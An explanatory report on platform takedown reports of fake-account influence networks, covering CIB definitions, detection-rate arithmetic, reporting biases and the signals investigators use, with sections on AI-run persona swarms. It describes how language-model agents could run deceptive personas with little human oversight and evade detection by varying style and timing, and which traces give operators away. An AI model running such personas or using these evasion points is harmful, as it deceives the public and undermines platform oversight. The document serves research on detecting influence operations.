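# Platform takedown reports as a guide to detecting AI-run persona networks, and what they reveal about undetected activity

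## Fake-account networks, takedown reports and AI-run personas

A fake-account network is a set of social media accounts, pages or groups that one operation controls but presents as separate people and organisations. Each account, page or group is an *asset*, and the invented person or organisation it pretends to be is a *persona*. Some operators want to sway an election or discredit a rival, and others want advertising money from the traffic. Since 2017 the large platforms have published takedown reports about networks they removed. These reports typically give the number of assets, the country the operators worked from and the audience they targeted. Language models can now write a network's posts and could in principle run its accounts as well, so it is no longer clear how much of this activity the platforms find and report.

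### Where takedown reports came from

The first disclosures concerned the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian "troll farm" in St Petersburg whose staff posted under invented identities. The IRA had used Facebook, Google, Twitter, Reddit and other services to influence the 2016 US presidential election. In *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting*, François and douek (2021) found that before that election the platforms generally had no clear policy against such operations and no team formally responsible for stopping them.

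Disclosure began hesitantly in April 2017, when Facebook's security staff published a white paper saying only that the company's data did not contradict the US government's attribution to Russia. According to Abramson (2017) in *Time*, Facebook said in September that it had connected about 470 inauthentic accounts and Pages to roughly 3,000 advertisements, which had cost about $100,000 between June 2015 and May 2017. The accounts belonged to the IRA, and most of the advertisements did not mention the election, according to PBS's *A Russian propaganda group purchased ads on Facebook during the 2016 election* (2017). Two weeks after Facebook's statement, Twitter announced that 22 of the roughly 450 accounts Facebook had shared with it had counterparts on its own service. Google published its findings on October 30, the day before a congressional hearing on the matter, and Reddit followed in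 March 2018.

By the end of 2018, all four companies had turned these one-off disclosures into standing policies, each with its own definition of what to report. Gleicher (2018), then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, listed five announcements from the second half of that year. Fixed reporting schedules came later, at Reddit in October 2019 and at Facebook and Google in the spring of 2020.

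Political pressure drove these disclosures, and platforms disclosed less where it was weaker. François and douek point to the 2017 French presidential election, which a Russian operation targeted with strikingly similar methods. French lawmakers made no comparable effort to uncover the operation, and no platform published detailed information about it. Companies began publishing takedown reports to show that they were acting, and nobody designed the reports to measure how much covert activity there is.

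### Coordinated inauthentic behaviour

Facebook (2018) began using the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" in its announcements on July 31 of that year, when it removed 32 Pages and accounts from Facebook and Instagram. The company, now Meta, still uses the term, usually abbreviated to CIB. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, briefly defines CIB as networks of assets "working together to mislead people using false identities". Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, which sets the rule the company enforces, is somewhat narrower. It limits CIB to particularly sophisticated deception in which false identities are central to the operation and the operators use "adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic". This excludes lone fake profiles, as well as crude networks, which fall under the wider heading of inauthentic behavior.

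Facebook's *December 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) defined CIB as coordinated efforts "to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal" with fake accounts at their centre. Meta has since removed from its policy the condition that operators primarily seek to manipulate public debate, so its counts of CIB networks from 2020 and 2026 do not measure quite the same thing.

Takedowns have never been based on what the posts say. Facebook (2018) explained why in October of that year, when it removed 559 Pages and 251 accounts, many of them run for profit. It said their stories and opinions were "often indistinguishable from legitimate political debate". CJR's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* quotes the company as saying that operators reuse genuine posts to build an audience, while real people unwittingly share memes that operators made. A rule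 based on content would punish some of those people and miss any operator who posted only borrowed or innocuous material.

Coordination alone is not enough either. Political campaigns routinely ask their supporters to post the same message on the same day, as the communication researcher Shannon McGregor has pointed out. Those volunteers are who they appear to be, unlike the people behind a CIB network, so Meta requires both concerted action and false identity. In the notes of Facebook's *Content Standards Forum* (2018), an internal policy meeting, staff were already describing behavioural enforcement as "difficult to scale and prone to false-positives" and worrying about removing genuine political speech.

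Camille François, then at the network analysis firm Graphika, put this choice into a wider scheme. François (2019), in *Actors, Behaviors, Content*, separates three grounds on which a platform can act against a deceptive campaign:

- **Actors:** who is behind the accounts. In April 2018 Facebook removed a batch of Pages and accounts solely because the IRA controlled them.
- **Behaviour:** which techniques the operators use, such as automated amplification, paid engagement or fake identities. CIB belongs here.
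- **Content:** what the posts contain. Pinterest's ban on false cures and anti-vaccination advice is an example.

A single campaign can be objectionable for several reasons. When Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines in March 2019, it cited only the operators' coordination and use of fake accounts. Later analysis of the same material found hate speech and doctored photographs of politicians in wheelchairs.

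Outsiders can check some of these grounds more easily than others. Any user can read a post and judge it, but platforms see far more than outsiders do of how accounts behave and who operates them. François calls this asymmetry "immense", and it is a large part of why researchers rely so heavily on takedown reports. The distinction between content and behaviour also matters for AI, because a model that only rewrites posts changes their content, which the CIB rule disregards, but a model that also controls when an account posts and whom it answers changes the account's behaviour.

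### From AI-assisted to AI-run networks

In an *AI-assisted* network, human operators use AI to write posts, make images or plan their work. In an *AI-run* network, language models decide what the accounts post and when, and people do little work per post. Most real networks will fall somewhere between using AI only to help with translation and full autonomy, so it helps to describe full autonomy precisely.

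*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in January 2026, defines a malicious AI swarm by five features. Its agents keep persistent identities and memory, so a persona can recall last month's argument and stay in character. They coordinate toward shared objectives while varying their tone and content. They adapt in real time to engagement, platform cues and people's replies. They work with minimal human oversight, and they can operate across several platforms.

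Older networks, by contrast, gained visibility through repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts. Schroeder and colleagues cite the IRA's 2016 Twitter operation as an example of how little that could achieve. One percent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the cost and slow pace of human labour, which models would relieve. They also expect detection to be a problem, because existing methods generally look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent, and a swarm could avoid that similarity by varying its slang and posting times. Much of this is projection, and they say the harms to democracy depend on how platforms are designed and governed.

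A later paper, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), ranks AI-enabled campaigns in four levels and describes the levels below the swarm.

| Level | What the models do | Who directs the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted content production | Write, translate, summarise or vary messages | Human operators |
| Coordinated synthetic personas | Help give many accounts distinct identities that push one line | Human operators, for the most part |
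| Adaptive multi-agent campaigning | Respond to engagement, change messages or targets, coordinate across accounts | The agents, with reduced human supervision |
| Goal-revising swarm | Also revise intermediate objectives and redistribute tasks | The agents, through repeated feedback |

The first two levels correspond to AI-assisted networks and the upper two to AI-run ones. A larger volume of accounts or posts does not raise a network's level. Thousands of synthetic accounts that repost central messages on a fixed schedule are automated and coordinated, but they do not adapt. The paper treats the top level as speculative.

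Most of the networks that Meta described in August 2026 fell in the lower half of this range. Meta's report, which mainly covers the first half of the year, identified some use of generative AI in every coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) network it described. The simplest use was an AI-generated profile photo. A Russian operation went further and invented a think tank, the "International Burke Institute", with fictitious analysts and journalists. It used AI to make their portraits and videos of them speaking to the camera. Meta calls these "full-stack synthetic personas" because AI supplies the face, the footage and the supporting biography. Only about 200 accounts followed the network's Pages, and about 200 followed its Instagram accounts.

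An influence-for-hire network in Israel came closer to the middle of the scale. It comprised 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts, and about 248,000 accounts followed those on Instagram. The operators connected clusters of automated accounts to a commercial AI service through its API. To make the network's main accounts look popular, the automated accounts mass-produced comments that fitted the posts they appeared under. This took little human work per post. But Meta does not describe the accounts as remembering earlier exchanges or changing tactics in response to results, so the case falls short of an adaptive campaign.

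Meta had not yet seen hostile actors make extensive use, at scale, of agentic systems, which are models that plan and carry out multi-step tasks and adjust to feedback. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues also found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were conducting influence operations at scale. They expect hybrids of human operators and AI to come first. Neither finding shows how common AI-run networks are, because both are based on networks that somebody detected and would miss a swarm that passed for a few hundred unrelated people.

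### Four measures of detection

How much a platform misses and how many innocent people it catches can be calculated once the right quantities are defined. In an invented example, 1,000 accounts are discussing a local election, and 20 of them belong to one fake network. A detector examines all 1,000 and flags 65.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts in the network | 16 | 4 | 20 |
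| Innocent accounts | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All accounts | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of monitored accounts that are targets, meaning the kind the detector is meant to find, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. The *detection rate*, also called recall, is the share of targets that the detector flags, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of innocent accounts that it flags, here 49 out of 980, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of flagged accounts that are targets, here 16 out of 65, or about 25%.

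The detector catches four fifths of the network and wrongly flags only one innocent account in twenty, yet three quarters of the accounts it flags are innocent. Innocent accounts outnumber fake ones 49 to 1, so a 5% error rate among them produces more flags than an 80% success rate among the fakes. Readers can easily confuse the false-positive rate (5% in this example) with the share of flags that are wrong (75%).

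Now suppose that investigators check all 65 accounts by hand, clear the 49 innocent ones and remove the other 16, all of which are fake. The platform accurately announces that it has taken down 16 accounts. Readers cannot work out the detection rate from that number alone, because they also need the total of 20 fake accounts, and the announcement omits the four that escaped. Likewise, a count of the networks a platform removed gives the numerator of a detection rate but not the denominator, which is the total number of networks, including those it missed.

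AI makes it harder to ignore the gap between the number of fake accounts platforms report and the number that exist. If a detector finds 16 of the 20 accounts in a human-run network, but only 8 after the operators hand the accounts to a language model, the published figure drops by half. It would drop by the same amount if the network had shrunk to 10 accounts and the detector worked as well as before. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know whether the signals that exposed human-run networks, which Meta maintains are still effective, also expose model-run accounts. They also need to know whether they can work out from the published counts, alone or with other evidence, how many networks the platforms missed.

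## How a network ends up in a takedown report

A fake-account network goes through several steps before it appears in a takedown report. Someone notices it, and investigators decide to take the case and work out which accounts belong together. The company then determines which rule the operators broke and who they are, and decides whether to tell the public. Networks drop out at every step, and platforms publish very little about those that do. Much of what outsiders know about them comes from comparing different platforms' reports.

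### The lead

A case begins with a *lead*, either a tip from outside the platform or an alert from its own systems. François and douek found that platforms credited tips from other platforms, journalists, civil society groups, cybersecurity firms and governments. Meta explains how the case began for only seven of the 18 CIB networks whose sizes it gives in its *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (March 2026) and *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026).

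| Report | Network | Assets removed | How the case began |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Iran, targeting the US | 304 | Internal investigation into suspected CIB in the region |
| March | Pakistan, targeting its own population | 45 | Information from an unnamed industry peer |
| August | Russia (Social Design Agency), targeting the EU and Ukraine | 21 | Enforcement against repeat offenders |
| August | Israel, targeting eight countries | 1,263 | Internal investigation into suspected CIB in the region |
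| August | Russia, targeting Hungary | 10 | Meta's own investigation |
| August | Russia ("International Burke Institute") | 24 | Information from OpenAI |
| August | Iran, targeting the US | 35 | Internal investigation |

Meta doesn't say what prompted 11 of the 18 cases, so nobody outside the company can work out what share depends on tips. The phrase "internal investigation" is also vague, since a newspaper article or a partner's report may have prompted the investigation. One of the 11, a Russian network aimed partly at Moldova, ran surveys through a fictitious research institute that the Slovak think tank GLOBSEC had already exposed. Meta credits GLOBSEC with highlighting the institute first but doesn't say whether that started the case.

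Companies also share leads. Meta passed its findings on a Russian network in sub-Saharan Africa to OpenAI, which then removed the same operators from its own service. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) credits Meta with leads in four entries. Reddit's chief technology officer wrote in 2019 that Reddit ran its own investigation whenever other platforms published such reports. One platform's discoveries therefore partly determine where others look, which makes it harder to estimate how many networks they all miss.

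A platform outside this exchange loses those leads. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta recalls press reports from early 2024 that X, formerly Twitter, had largely withdrawn from the exchange. The Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group where DiResta analysed takedowns, found that dozens of accounts Meta had already identified were still active on X, including 81 with links to China.

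An operation can also be missing from the counts because the platform blocks it successfully. Doppelganger, which Meta calls the most persistent Russian influence operation it tracks, tries to place large numbers of ads from accounts it constantly replaces. Meta says its automated systems typically block the ads before anyone sees them. The August report describes the campaign at length but gives no total of the accounts involved, so Doppelganger's main campaign adds nothing to the asset figures.

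### Choosing cases and linking accounts

Investigators cannot follow every lead. François and douek write that a platform may leave a network alone because of staffing and other internal constraints, competing priorities or commercial considerations. They also cite reporting and independent analyses which suggest that geography and public relations influence the choice. Meta and Google do not publish how many leads they set aside, so outsiders cannot tell how much activity is missed as a result, or in which countries.

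Once they take a case, investigators need evidence that the same people control the accounts. Much of it is technical data that only the platform holds. If the evidence is too weak, the case ends. In October 2019, after other companies had reported coordinated activity about Hong Kong, Reddit examined two of its forums where low-quality, one-sided posts on the subject were common. It found no indicators of widespread coordination and concluded that the users seemed genuine. Reddit may well have been right, but it would have found the same thing if a network had been run well enough to leave no traces.

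Investigators also have to decide where one network stops and another starts, and different investigators could divide the same accounts into more networks or fewer. Meta treats the Israeli operation in the table as a single network, although it probably worked for several clients and ran separate campaigns in different countries. In the same report, Meta gives separate figures for three networks run by organisations behind Doppelganger. It also removed "multiple clusters" linked to one of those organisations, the Social Design Agency, but published the size of only one cluster, as an example.

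Meta counts each network once, though networks vary widely in size. The smallest in the two 2026 reports had 6 Facebook accounts and 4 Pages, while the largest, the Israeli operation, had 1,263 assets.

### Which rule the operators broke

The company now has a set of linked accounts and must decide what to call them. François and douek compared how four platforms made this decision. They used Disinfodex, a database of public disclosures, to count the campaigns each platform had announced by August 31, 2021.

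| Platform | Its term | What qualified | Campaigns disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Coordinated inauthentic behavior | Coordinated deception with fake accounts at its centre, foreign or domestic | 157 |
| Google | Coordinated influence operation campaigns | Never precisely defined | 65 |
| Twitter | Information operations | Manipulation that Twitter could reliably attribute to a government or state-linked actor | 38 |
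| Reddit | Suspected manipulation | Loosely defined, including spam and "community interference" | 3 |

Facebook's total is about four times Twitter's, but this does not mean four times as many operations used Facebook. Twitter presumably suspended any networks it found that were run by private firms or domestic political groups, but it could not include them in its public archive. Facebook removed and disclosed two American networks, one linked to the conservative youth organisation Turning Point USA and the other to the political consultant Roger Stone. Both had spread to other platforms, and neither appeared in Twitter's or Google's disclosures.

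Independent researchers repeatedly exposed Spamouflage, a large China-based operation named for its spam-like mass of poor-quality posts. As of 2021, Google listed takedowns of the operation in its quarterly bulletin and Twitter put them in its archive, but Facebook's CIB reports did not include them, and Facebook gave no reason. Twitter's decision was also odd, because there was no public agreement that anyone could reliably trace the operation to a state.

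François and douek call the categories that border on influence operations their "closest cousins". A network may break the rules on spam, hate speech or harassment as well as the rule on covert influence, and the company chooses which to apply. Sometimes automated spam filters remove the accounts before the influence team sees them, so nobody makes a deliberate choice. If the accounts are removed under the influence rule, the public gets a description of the case and perhaps some data, but if they are removed under the spam rule, they are only counted in a total of many millions.

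Facebook once tried to describe this boundary. In *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, Gleicher (2020) noted that the company "routinely" acted against deception that did not amount to CIB, and presented the report as the first of a series. A year later, François and douek found no second instalment. Meta's list of its threat reports, as updated in May 2026, still has none.

The August 2026 report shows how much classification can affect the CIB totals. Meta disabled more than 575,000 Facebook accounts that had been created by script, mostly in Pakistan, and then left largely unused. It concluded that they were probably being kept for scammers, so that they would look old and established when used. Meta classified the case as fraud, so it isn't among the 18 CIB networks in the two reports. Those networks had 3,425 assets in all, and this case was almost 170 times as large.

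The 575,000 accounts had few or no posts and connections, and they had not yet deceived anyone. Meta thinks the people who made them probably meant to supply other operators, though it can't rule out that they planned to use the accounts themselves. Influence operators also buy from such suppliers. In the same report, Meta describes a pro-Russian network in France and Spain that had apparently obtained some of its fake profiles from account farms. If an influence operator had bought fifty of the Pakistani accounts and started posting before Meta acted, they could have been reported as a small CIB network. Accounts made the same way can therefore be classified as fraud or covert influence, depending on who buys them and when the platform finds them.

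A network's purpose can also decide its label. Meta removed more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that posted AI-generated images and emotive religious or political messages to attract Americans. The accounts appeared to belong to people in many countries, but Meta traced the core of the network to individuals in Nigeria. Although the network resembled CIB as Meta briefly defines it, Meta classified it as a scam because the operators were looking for targets for gift-card fraud.

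TikTok's reporting has the same problem with units. According to the South China Morning Post's *TikTok shuts down ‘covert influence networks’ targeting Philippines midterm elections*, the company said in 2025 that it had shut down three covert networks and removed more than one million fake or spam accounts aimed at users in the Philippines. A reader could take either figure as the scale of manipulation before the vote.

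### Who was behind it

Attribution means naming the country, organisation or people responsible for a network. The platform can see internet addresses, login patterns and devices. DiResta points out that this data may make a company confident that operators worked from China without showing who employed them or whether the Chinese government directed them.

Meta's wording reflects these differences. It attributes the Pakistani network in the table to the public relations wing of the country's military, and another network, with high confidence, to Ruposters, a Moscow news aggregator. For many of the rest, it reports only "links" to people in a given country. The listed country of origin may reveal little about who was behind a network. Meta lists one network as originating in France and Spain, although it believes the freelancers who ran it were probably working for Russian individuals who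 wanted to hide their involvement.

Platforms also sometimes misattribute accounts. In February 2019, Twitter corrected its earlier disclosures about the IRA because it had wrongly connected 228 accounts to Russia. After getting more information, it linked them to Venezuela instead.

Platforms differ in whether they disclose networks they cannot attribute. Twitter's archive excluded any case without a reliable state link, so operators who hid a government's role well enough would have escaped public notice even after losing their accounts. Meta can disclose a network under its CIB rule without identifying a sponsor. Google publishes cases with no stated origin, and about half of the 158 entries in its *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) name no country or territory from which the operators worked.

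These practices also affect comparisons between countries. Meta's August report attributes 53 of the CIB networks the company has disrupted since it began reporting to Russia, 41 to Iran and 14 to China. These counts depend on what Meta found, how it divided that activity into networks, and which networks it could trace. China ranks low by this measure, but in Google's bulletins a single China-linked network accounts for thousands of YouTube channels each quarter.

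### The decision to publish

François and douek observe that regular reports lead readers to assume that any campaign a platform has found will be in the report. Facebook encouraged this assumption by stating that its monthly reports covered every network it had removed under the CIB rule, a claim that outsiders could not check. The assumption was false at Twitter. By October 2021 the company had added nothing to its archive for about eight months, although its investigators were still working on such operations. It had also acted against a Russia-linked campaign known as NAEBC that never appeared in the archive.

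In its March 2026 report, Meta still aims to cover CIB networks "comprehensively", while it selects examples of fraud and other harms. According to its introduction, the CIB chapter has two long case studies and summaries of six other operations, but it contains only four summaries. Meta may have withdrawn two cases late or miscounted. A researcher building a dataset from the report has to decide whether to count six networks or eight.

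Platforms publish all of this voluntarily, and François and douek argue that this gives nearly everyone involved a reason to bend the categories. Their central point is that transparency depends on the label. Calling a case an influence operation invites detailed scrutiny, while calling it spam invites almost none, so a company that fears criticism has a reason to choose spam. A company under pressure to look vigilant may instead apply the influence label to doubtful cases. Because the definitions are vague, either choice is easy to defend.

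Companies that disclose the most about manipulation can also receive the most blame, whether or not they hosted most of it. After Facebook and Twitter acted against the network linked to Turning Point USA, critics asked why they had not moved sooner or gone further. Google did not disclose whether it had looked for related activity, and nobody criticised it for that.

Outside parties have interests of their own:

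- Researchers may press for the influence label because it brings public acknowledgement of their work.
- Governments can use tips against rivals. Facebook removed a network run by people associated with the French military, which targeted Mali and the Central African Republic and focused on countering Russian efforts there. Politico then revealed that the French government had been emailing Facebook evidence about Russia's campaigns in Africa.
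- Some operators want to be caught. In 2018 the IRA boasted online that it controlled the US midterm elections, apparently hoping that the exposure would make it look powerful.

François and douek establish that the same operation could produce a detailed case study on one platform and no public trace on another. They do not show how often these incentives changed a decision, and they could hardly do so, since only the companies know which cases they reclassified or withheld.

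### What the platforms publish now

Meta now reports less often than it used to. Its list of reports begins with occasional posts in 2017. It then published monthly CIB reports from early 2020 to January 2022, with a few months missing, followed by quarterly threat reports until the first quarter of 2025. A single report covered the next two quarters, and Meta has published a report every half-year since then.

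Anyone who plots takedowns by the dates in the new report titles will put them in the wrong period. The CIB chapter of the "H1 2026" report covers networks that Meta removed in the last quarter of 2025, and the "H2 2026" report deals mainly with the first half of 2026. Meta's own summary page, *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), describes the March report as covering "the first part of 2026".

Meta lets vetted researchers study formerly public posts from removed networks in its Influence Operations Research Archive. It also publishes threat indicators, such as the web domains that operators used, on GitHub, where anyone can compare them with activity elsewhere. Researchers can use this material to check how a known network behaved, but not to learn about cases that Meta left out.

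Google publishes more entries than Meta but gives far less detail about each one. A typical entry has one sentence on how many YouTube channels Google closed and another on the language and political slant of their content. Google provides no account names, sample posts or audience figures, and it rarely explains how a case began. In the second quarter of 2026, it credited outside leads in three entries, two from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and one from Meta.

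TikTok has moved toward publishing more detail. The Boston Globe (2024) reported in May 2024 that the company would separate its influence takedowns from its general quarterly report, partly to publish sooner after removal. Most of the operations TikTok had listed so far that year came from the country they targeted. By September 2025, TikTok (2025) was calling these reports monthly disclosures. The NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that tests platforms by buying fake engagement, judged TikTok the only major platform to publish detailed information on covert operations and enforcement during the period it studied. That assessment is hard to reconcile with Meta's long case studies, and it may reflect the centre's criteria and reporting period as much as the companies' practices.

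Before it became X, Twitter gave outside researchers data on the networks it removed. On October 26, 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought the company, it released posts from six networks that had targeted the US midterms, three linked to China and three to Iran. DiResta and colleagues found that 592,333 of the 705,864 tweets, or 84%, had received no likes. Without the data, readers would have known only that foreign networks had posted hundreds of thousands of times before an election.

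In August 2026 X reported a "bot farm" of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, in what DiResta describes as the company's first public takedown announcement in years. About 200 of the accounts had posted about American AI and energy policy, claiming, for example, that data centres were raising household electricity bills. As TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* noted, the company did not describe the operators or their ties to China, give engagement figures, or explain what the other accounts were doing.

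Readers therefore cannot tell from X's statement whether it had found a campaign against data centres or a large spam operation that touched on the subject. X also did not make clear how many accounts it had removed, adding only that it suspends accounts that violate its authenticity policy. Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, reconstructed some of the activity and found that the network apparently had almost no audience. Yet according to DiResta, politicians were already speaking as though all 200,000 accounts had been stirring up opposition to data centres. She has a stake in the argument, having spent years doing the kind of outside analysis whose loss she regrets, but she is right that the figures are missing.

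### Why the totals rise and fall

Around the 2020 US election, commentators praised the platforms for finding more influence operations and removing them sooner, but François and douek noted that better detection was only one possible explanation for the increase. There might also have been more operations to find, or the companies might have applied the label more freely. The reports did not estimate the total number of operations, including undetected ones, so readers could not tell these explanations apart.

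The total number of takedowns can be misleading. Suppose that 100 networks are active and that 80% of those reaching each of the six steps pass it. The published count is 100 × 0.8⁶, or about 26. If the company then files more cases as spam, so that only 60% pass the step where it chooses which rule to apply, the count becomes 100 × 0.8⁵ × 0.6, or about 20. Takedowns have fallen by a quarter although the operators have changed nothing. If the number of active networks had meanwhile grown from 100 to 133, the count would have stayed at about 26, hiding the growth.

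The invented percentages are tidier than reality, since investigators can also raise the count by splitting one operation into several. But Google's bulletins contain a real case of the same problem. Adding up the entries for the first two quarters of 2026 gives these totals:

| Measure | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 91 | 158 | +74% |
| Entries that name a place of origin | 82 | 80 | −2% |
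| Entries that name none | 9 | 78 | nearly ninefold |
| YouTube channels closed | 15,730 | 18,524 | +18% |
| Channels closed outside the largest China-linked network | 9,778 | 9,351 | −4% |

A reader could conclude from this that influence operations on YouTube had surged, grown modestly or declined slightly. The entire increase in entries comes from cases without a stated origin. Google may have found many more campaigns that it could not trace, or it may have begun to list cases it previously left out. Google also lists its continuing investigation of the large China-linked network once a month, so several entries can refer to the same network.

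Similar totals can also hide a change in what the platform removed. PPC Land's *Google terminates over 18,500 channels in Q3 2025 influence operations* counted 18,532 closed channels in that quarter's bulletin, eight more than in the second quarter of 2026. The 2025 operations came from nine countries, and most of the channels were linked to Russia. In the 2026 quarter, Google named more than twenty places of origin, and the single China-linked network accounted for half the channels.

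Meta's figures need the same care. The March report gives sizes for 6 networks and the August report for 12, but the first covers one quarter and the second mainly two, so the rate was about six networks a quarter in both. The number of assets per quarter fell, from 1,544 in the single quarter to 1,881 over roughly two, and the Israeli network made up two thirds of the later figure. If Meta had found that network a few months earlier, the March total would have been far larger and the August total would have been only 618, even if the operators had done nothing differently.

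## The signals platform investigators use

Outsiders can see a network's posts, profiles and followers. The platform also holds login records, phone numbers, payment details and the history of each account and Page. Operators create most of this private evidence by running the accounts, so a language model that only improves the posts does not remove it.

### The kill chain

Meta organises this evidence with the Online Operations Kill Chain, a list of the steps an operation may take between getting online and recovering from a takedown. Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, based the list on the abuses that Meta's threat intelligence teams handle, which include espionage and fraud as well as influence campaigns. It has ten phases:

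1. Acquiring assets: operators obtain email addresses, phone numbers, accounts, websites and sometimes an office.
2. Disguising assets: they give the accounts names, faces and life stories.
3. Gathering information: they follow trending topics or look up people to target.
4. Coordinating and planning: they divide up the work or automate posting.
5. Testing defences: they try out material to see what the platform removes.
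6. Evading detection: they keep changing details that filters might recognise.
7. Indiscriminate engagement: they post without trying to reach anyone in particular.
8. Targeted engagement: they buy ads, reply to chosen people or use an audience's hashtags.
9. Compromising assets: they break into other people's accounts.
10. Enabling longevity: they replace lost accounts or otherwise try to survive a takedown.

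An operation can skip phases, and a platform that blocks any one of them can disrupt at least part of the operation. Investigators can use the order of the phases to look for the earliest point at which they could have acted. Nimmo and Hutchins imagine a network that opens accounts through an obscure email provider, gives them AI-generated profile photos and then spams links to state media. A platform that waits for the links acts after users have seen them. It may find the next batch of accounts before they post if it looks for the email provider and the photos together, since searching for either one alone would also flag innocent people.

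Platforms generally have the best view of the infrastructure behind an operation, while outside researchers can follow its behaviour across several platforms. Nimmo and Hutchins warn against exaggerating this difference, because outsiders sometimes also uncover a lot of infrastructure.

### Traces of shared control

When one person runs many accounts, several of them tend to log in from the same phone or computer. In the gift-card fraud network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages, Meta found a small number of devices connected to a disproportionately large number of accounts. Careful operators use "clean" devices that have no connection to their other accounts. Meta still caught an Iranian network that did this, aimed at Nigeria, South Africa and other African countries, and another, aimed at Azerbaijan, that assigned separate operators and devices to each of its media brands.

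Each login also comes from an IP address, which indicates roughly where the user is. A proxy relays the connection through a machine elsewhere, so the platform sees that machine's address instead. The Iranian network of 35 accounts that posed as Americans used only US and Canadian addresses belonging to proxy or hosting services. These addresses hid the operators' location, but they can also look suspicious, because a student in Atlanta would not normally log in through a hosting company. Such an address proves little on its own, since many people use these services for privacy.

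Websites leave similar traces. In its report on the second and third quarters of 2025, Meta described an Iranian operation called Endless Mayfly, which had relied for years on one small Iranian hosting provider and a few addresses. Early in 2024, many of its sites moved to new addresses at the same time, apparently to obscure the connection between them, but the simultaneous move revealed that connection. The sites also shared a combination of analytics tags, plugins and footer designs so rare that a public search led Meta to a web designer who had run a core part of the network Meta removed in 2018.

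Phone numbers and payments can contradict a persona's story. One Russian network registered accounts with numbers from the places where its personas supposedly lived. The network behind the fictitious International Burke Institute spent about $6,400 on ads, mostly in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales, although the institute claimed to be in Israel and mainly addressed a French audience. A Chinese network aimed at Taiwan paid partly in Taiwan dollars, which Meta thinks was an attempt to look legitimate. Meta does not say how much it relied on currencies in any of these cases. Some networks buy no ads, while a Romanian one that Meta reported in May 2025 had spent about $177,000 on them.

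Timing can reveal scripts and planning. Genuine users join on different days, whereas the software that made the 575,000 dormant accounts in Pakistan created them in bursts. Those accounts hardly did anything, so Meta could not find them by their behaviour. It relied partly on unspecified registration details and partly on the accounts' names. The software had strung Hindi letters together without regard for the language, which made some names unpronounceable. This clue depended on crude software, and a language model could easily supply ordinary Hindi names.

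Operators often let accounts and Pages age before using them. The Russian network that targeted Hungary's 2026 election created some of its Pages months in advance and filled them with legitimate news. It then renamed them all at the same time, just before starting its campaign. The Pages looked established because of their age, but the simultaneous renaming linked them to each other.

Someone also has to administer each Page. If one fake profile runs several supposedly independent news outlets, the platform can connect them even when readers see no link. The network in France and Spain ran local-looking Pages through fake profiles. It also used the same ad images as other known Russian operations at the same time as they did.

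Investigators compare these signals with those of networks they have already removed. Meta linked a Chinese network it took down in early 2025 to two it had reported in September 2022 and February 2024. Nimmo and Hutchins count a returning network as new if it has changed most of its procedures for acquiring and disguising assets. AI makes new disguises easier to create, which could help the same operators meet the disguise half of this test and be counted in the totals as another network.

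Some operators avoid many of these traces by hiring real people. Meta described two campaigns in sub-Saharan Africa in which local freelancers, many of them social media managers, worked on projects that were probably Russian. The larger campaign had 67 Facebook accounts, 70 Pages and 2 Groups, spent about $107,300 on ads and attracted about 621,400 Page followers. The freelancers mostly used their own established accounts, and in most cases Meta had no evidence that they knew who was ultimately paying. They revealed their coordination by running nearly identical ads, often within two days of one another, and by misspelling country names in the same odd ways. When Meta removed freelancers, the sponsors quickly hired replacements.

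### The early-stage Iranian network

In March 2026, Meta used the kill chain to analyse an Iranian network it had removed in late 2025. The operation began on X in 2024 with dozens of fictitious Americans who shared one another's posts. It expanded to Facebook and Instagram in the summer of 2025, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. It had 8 Facebook accounts, 2 Facebook Pages and 294 Instagram accounts. Most of it targeted English speakers in the United States, but a smaller, earlier part targeted Iraq in Arabic.

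Iranian operators can hide their location when acquiring accounts by using clean devices and proxy or cloud addresses. Meta nevertheless found signals that connected the accounts to people in Iran. It does not identify those signals, and doing so would help future operators. Meta's investigators established that the accounts belonged together by combining technical evidence with the accounts' shared behaviour. The Record also mentions links to Iranian operations that Meta had previously identified.

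The operators divided the accounts into two groups. A small core of "creators" had detailed biographies and produced original material. Their personas included an American political scientist with a doctorate, a women's rights activist and an Albanian cartoonist. Several AI-generated photographs showed the same invented person in different settings, as a real user's pictures would. The operators also ran a fake media brand, Insighted 360. A larger group of simpler "amplifiers" liked, shared and commented on the creators' posts.

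To reach real users, the creators reshared posts by prominent pro-Palestinian figures, added their own captions and tagged the original posters, probably hoping for a reply or repost. David Agranovich, Meta's director of global threat disruption, told reporters that such operations often build credibility and relationships before they introduce political messages.

Meta says it caught the network before it built an authentic audience, and that real communities barely engaged with it. But about 41,000 accounts followed the Instagram personas, and the network's own accounts could have made up less than 1% of those followers. Meta does not say who the rest were. It credits both its automated systems and an internal investigation with finding the network, but does not explain which came first.

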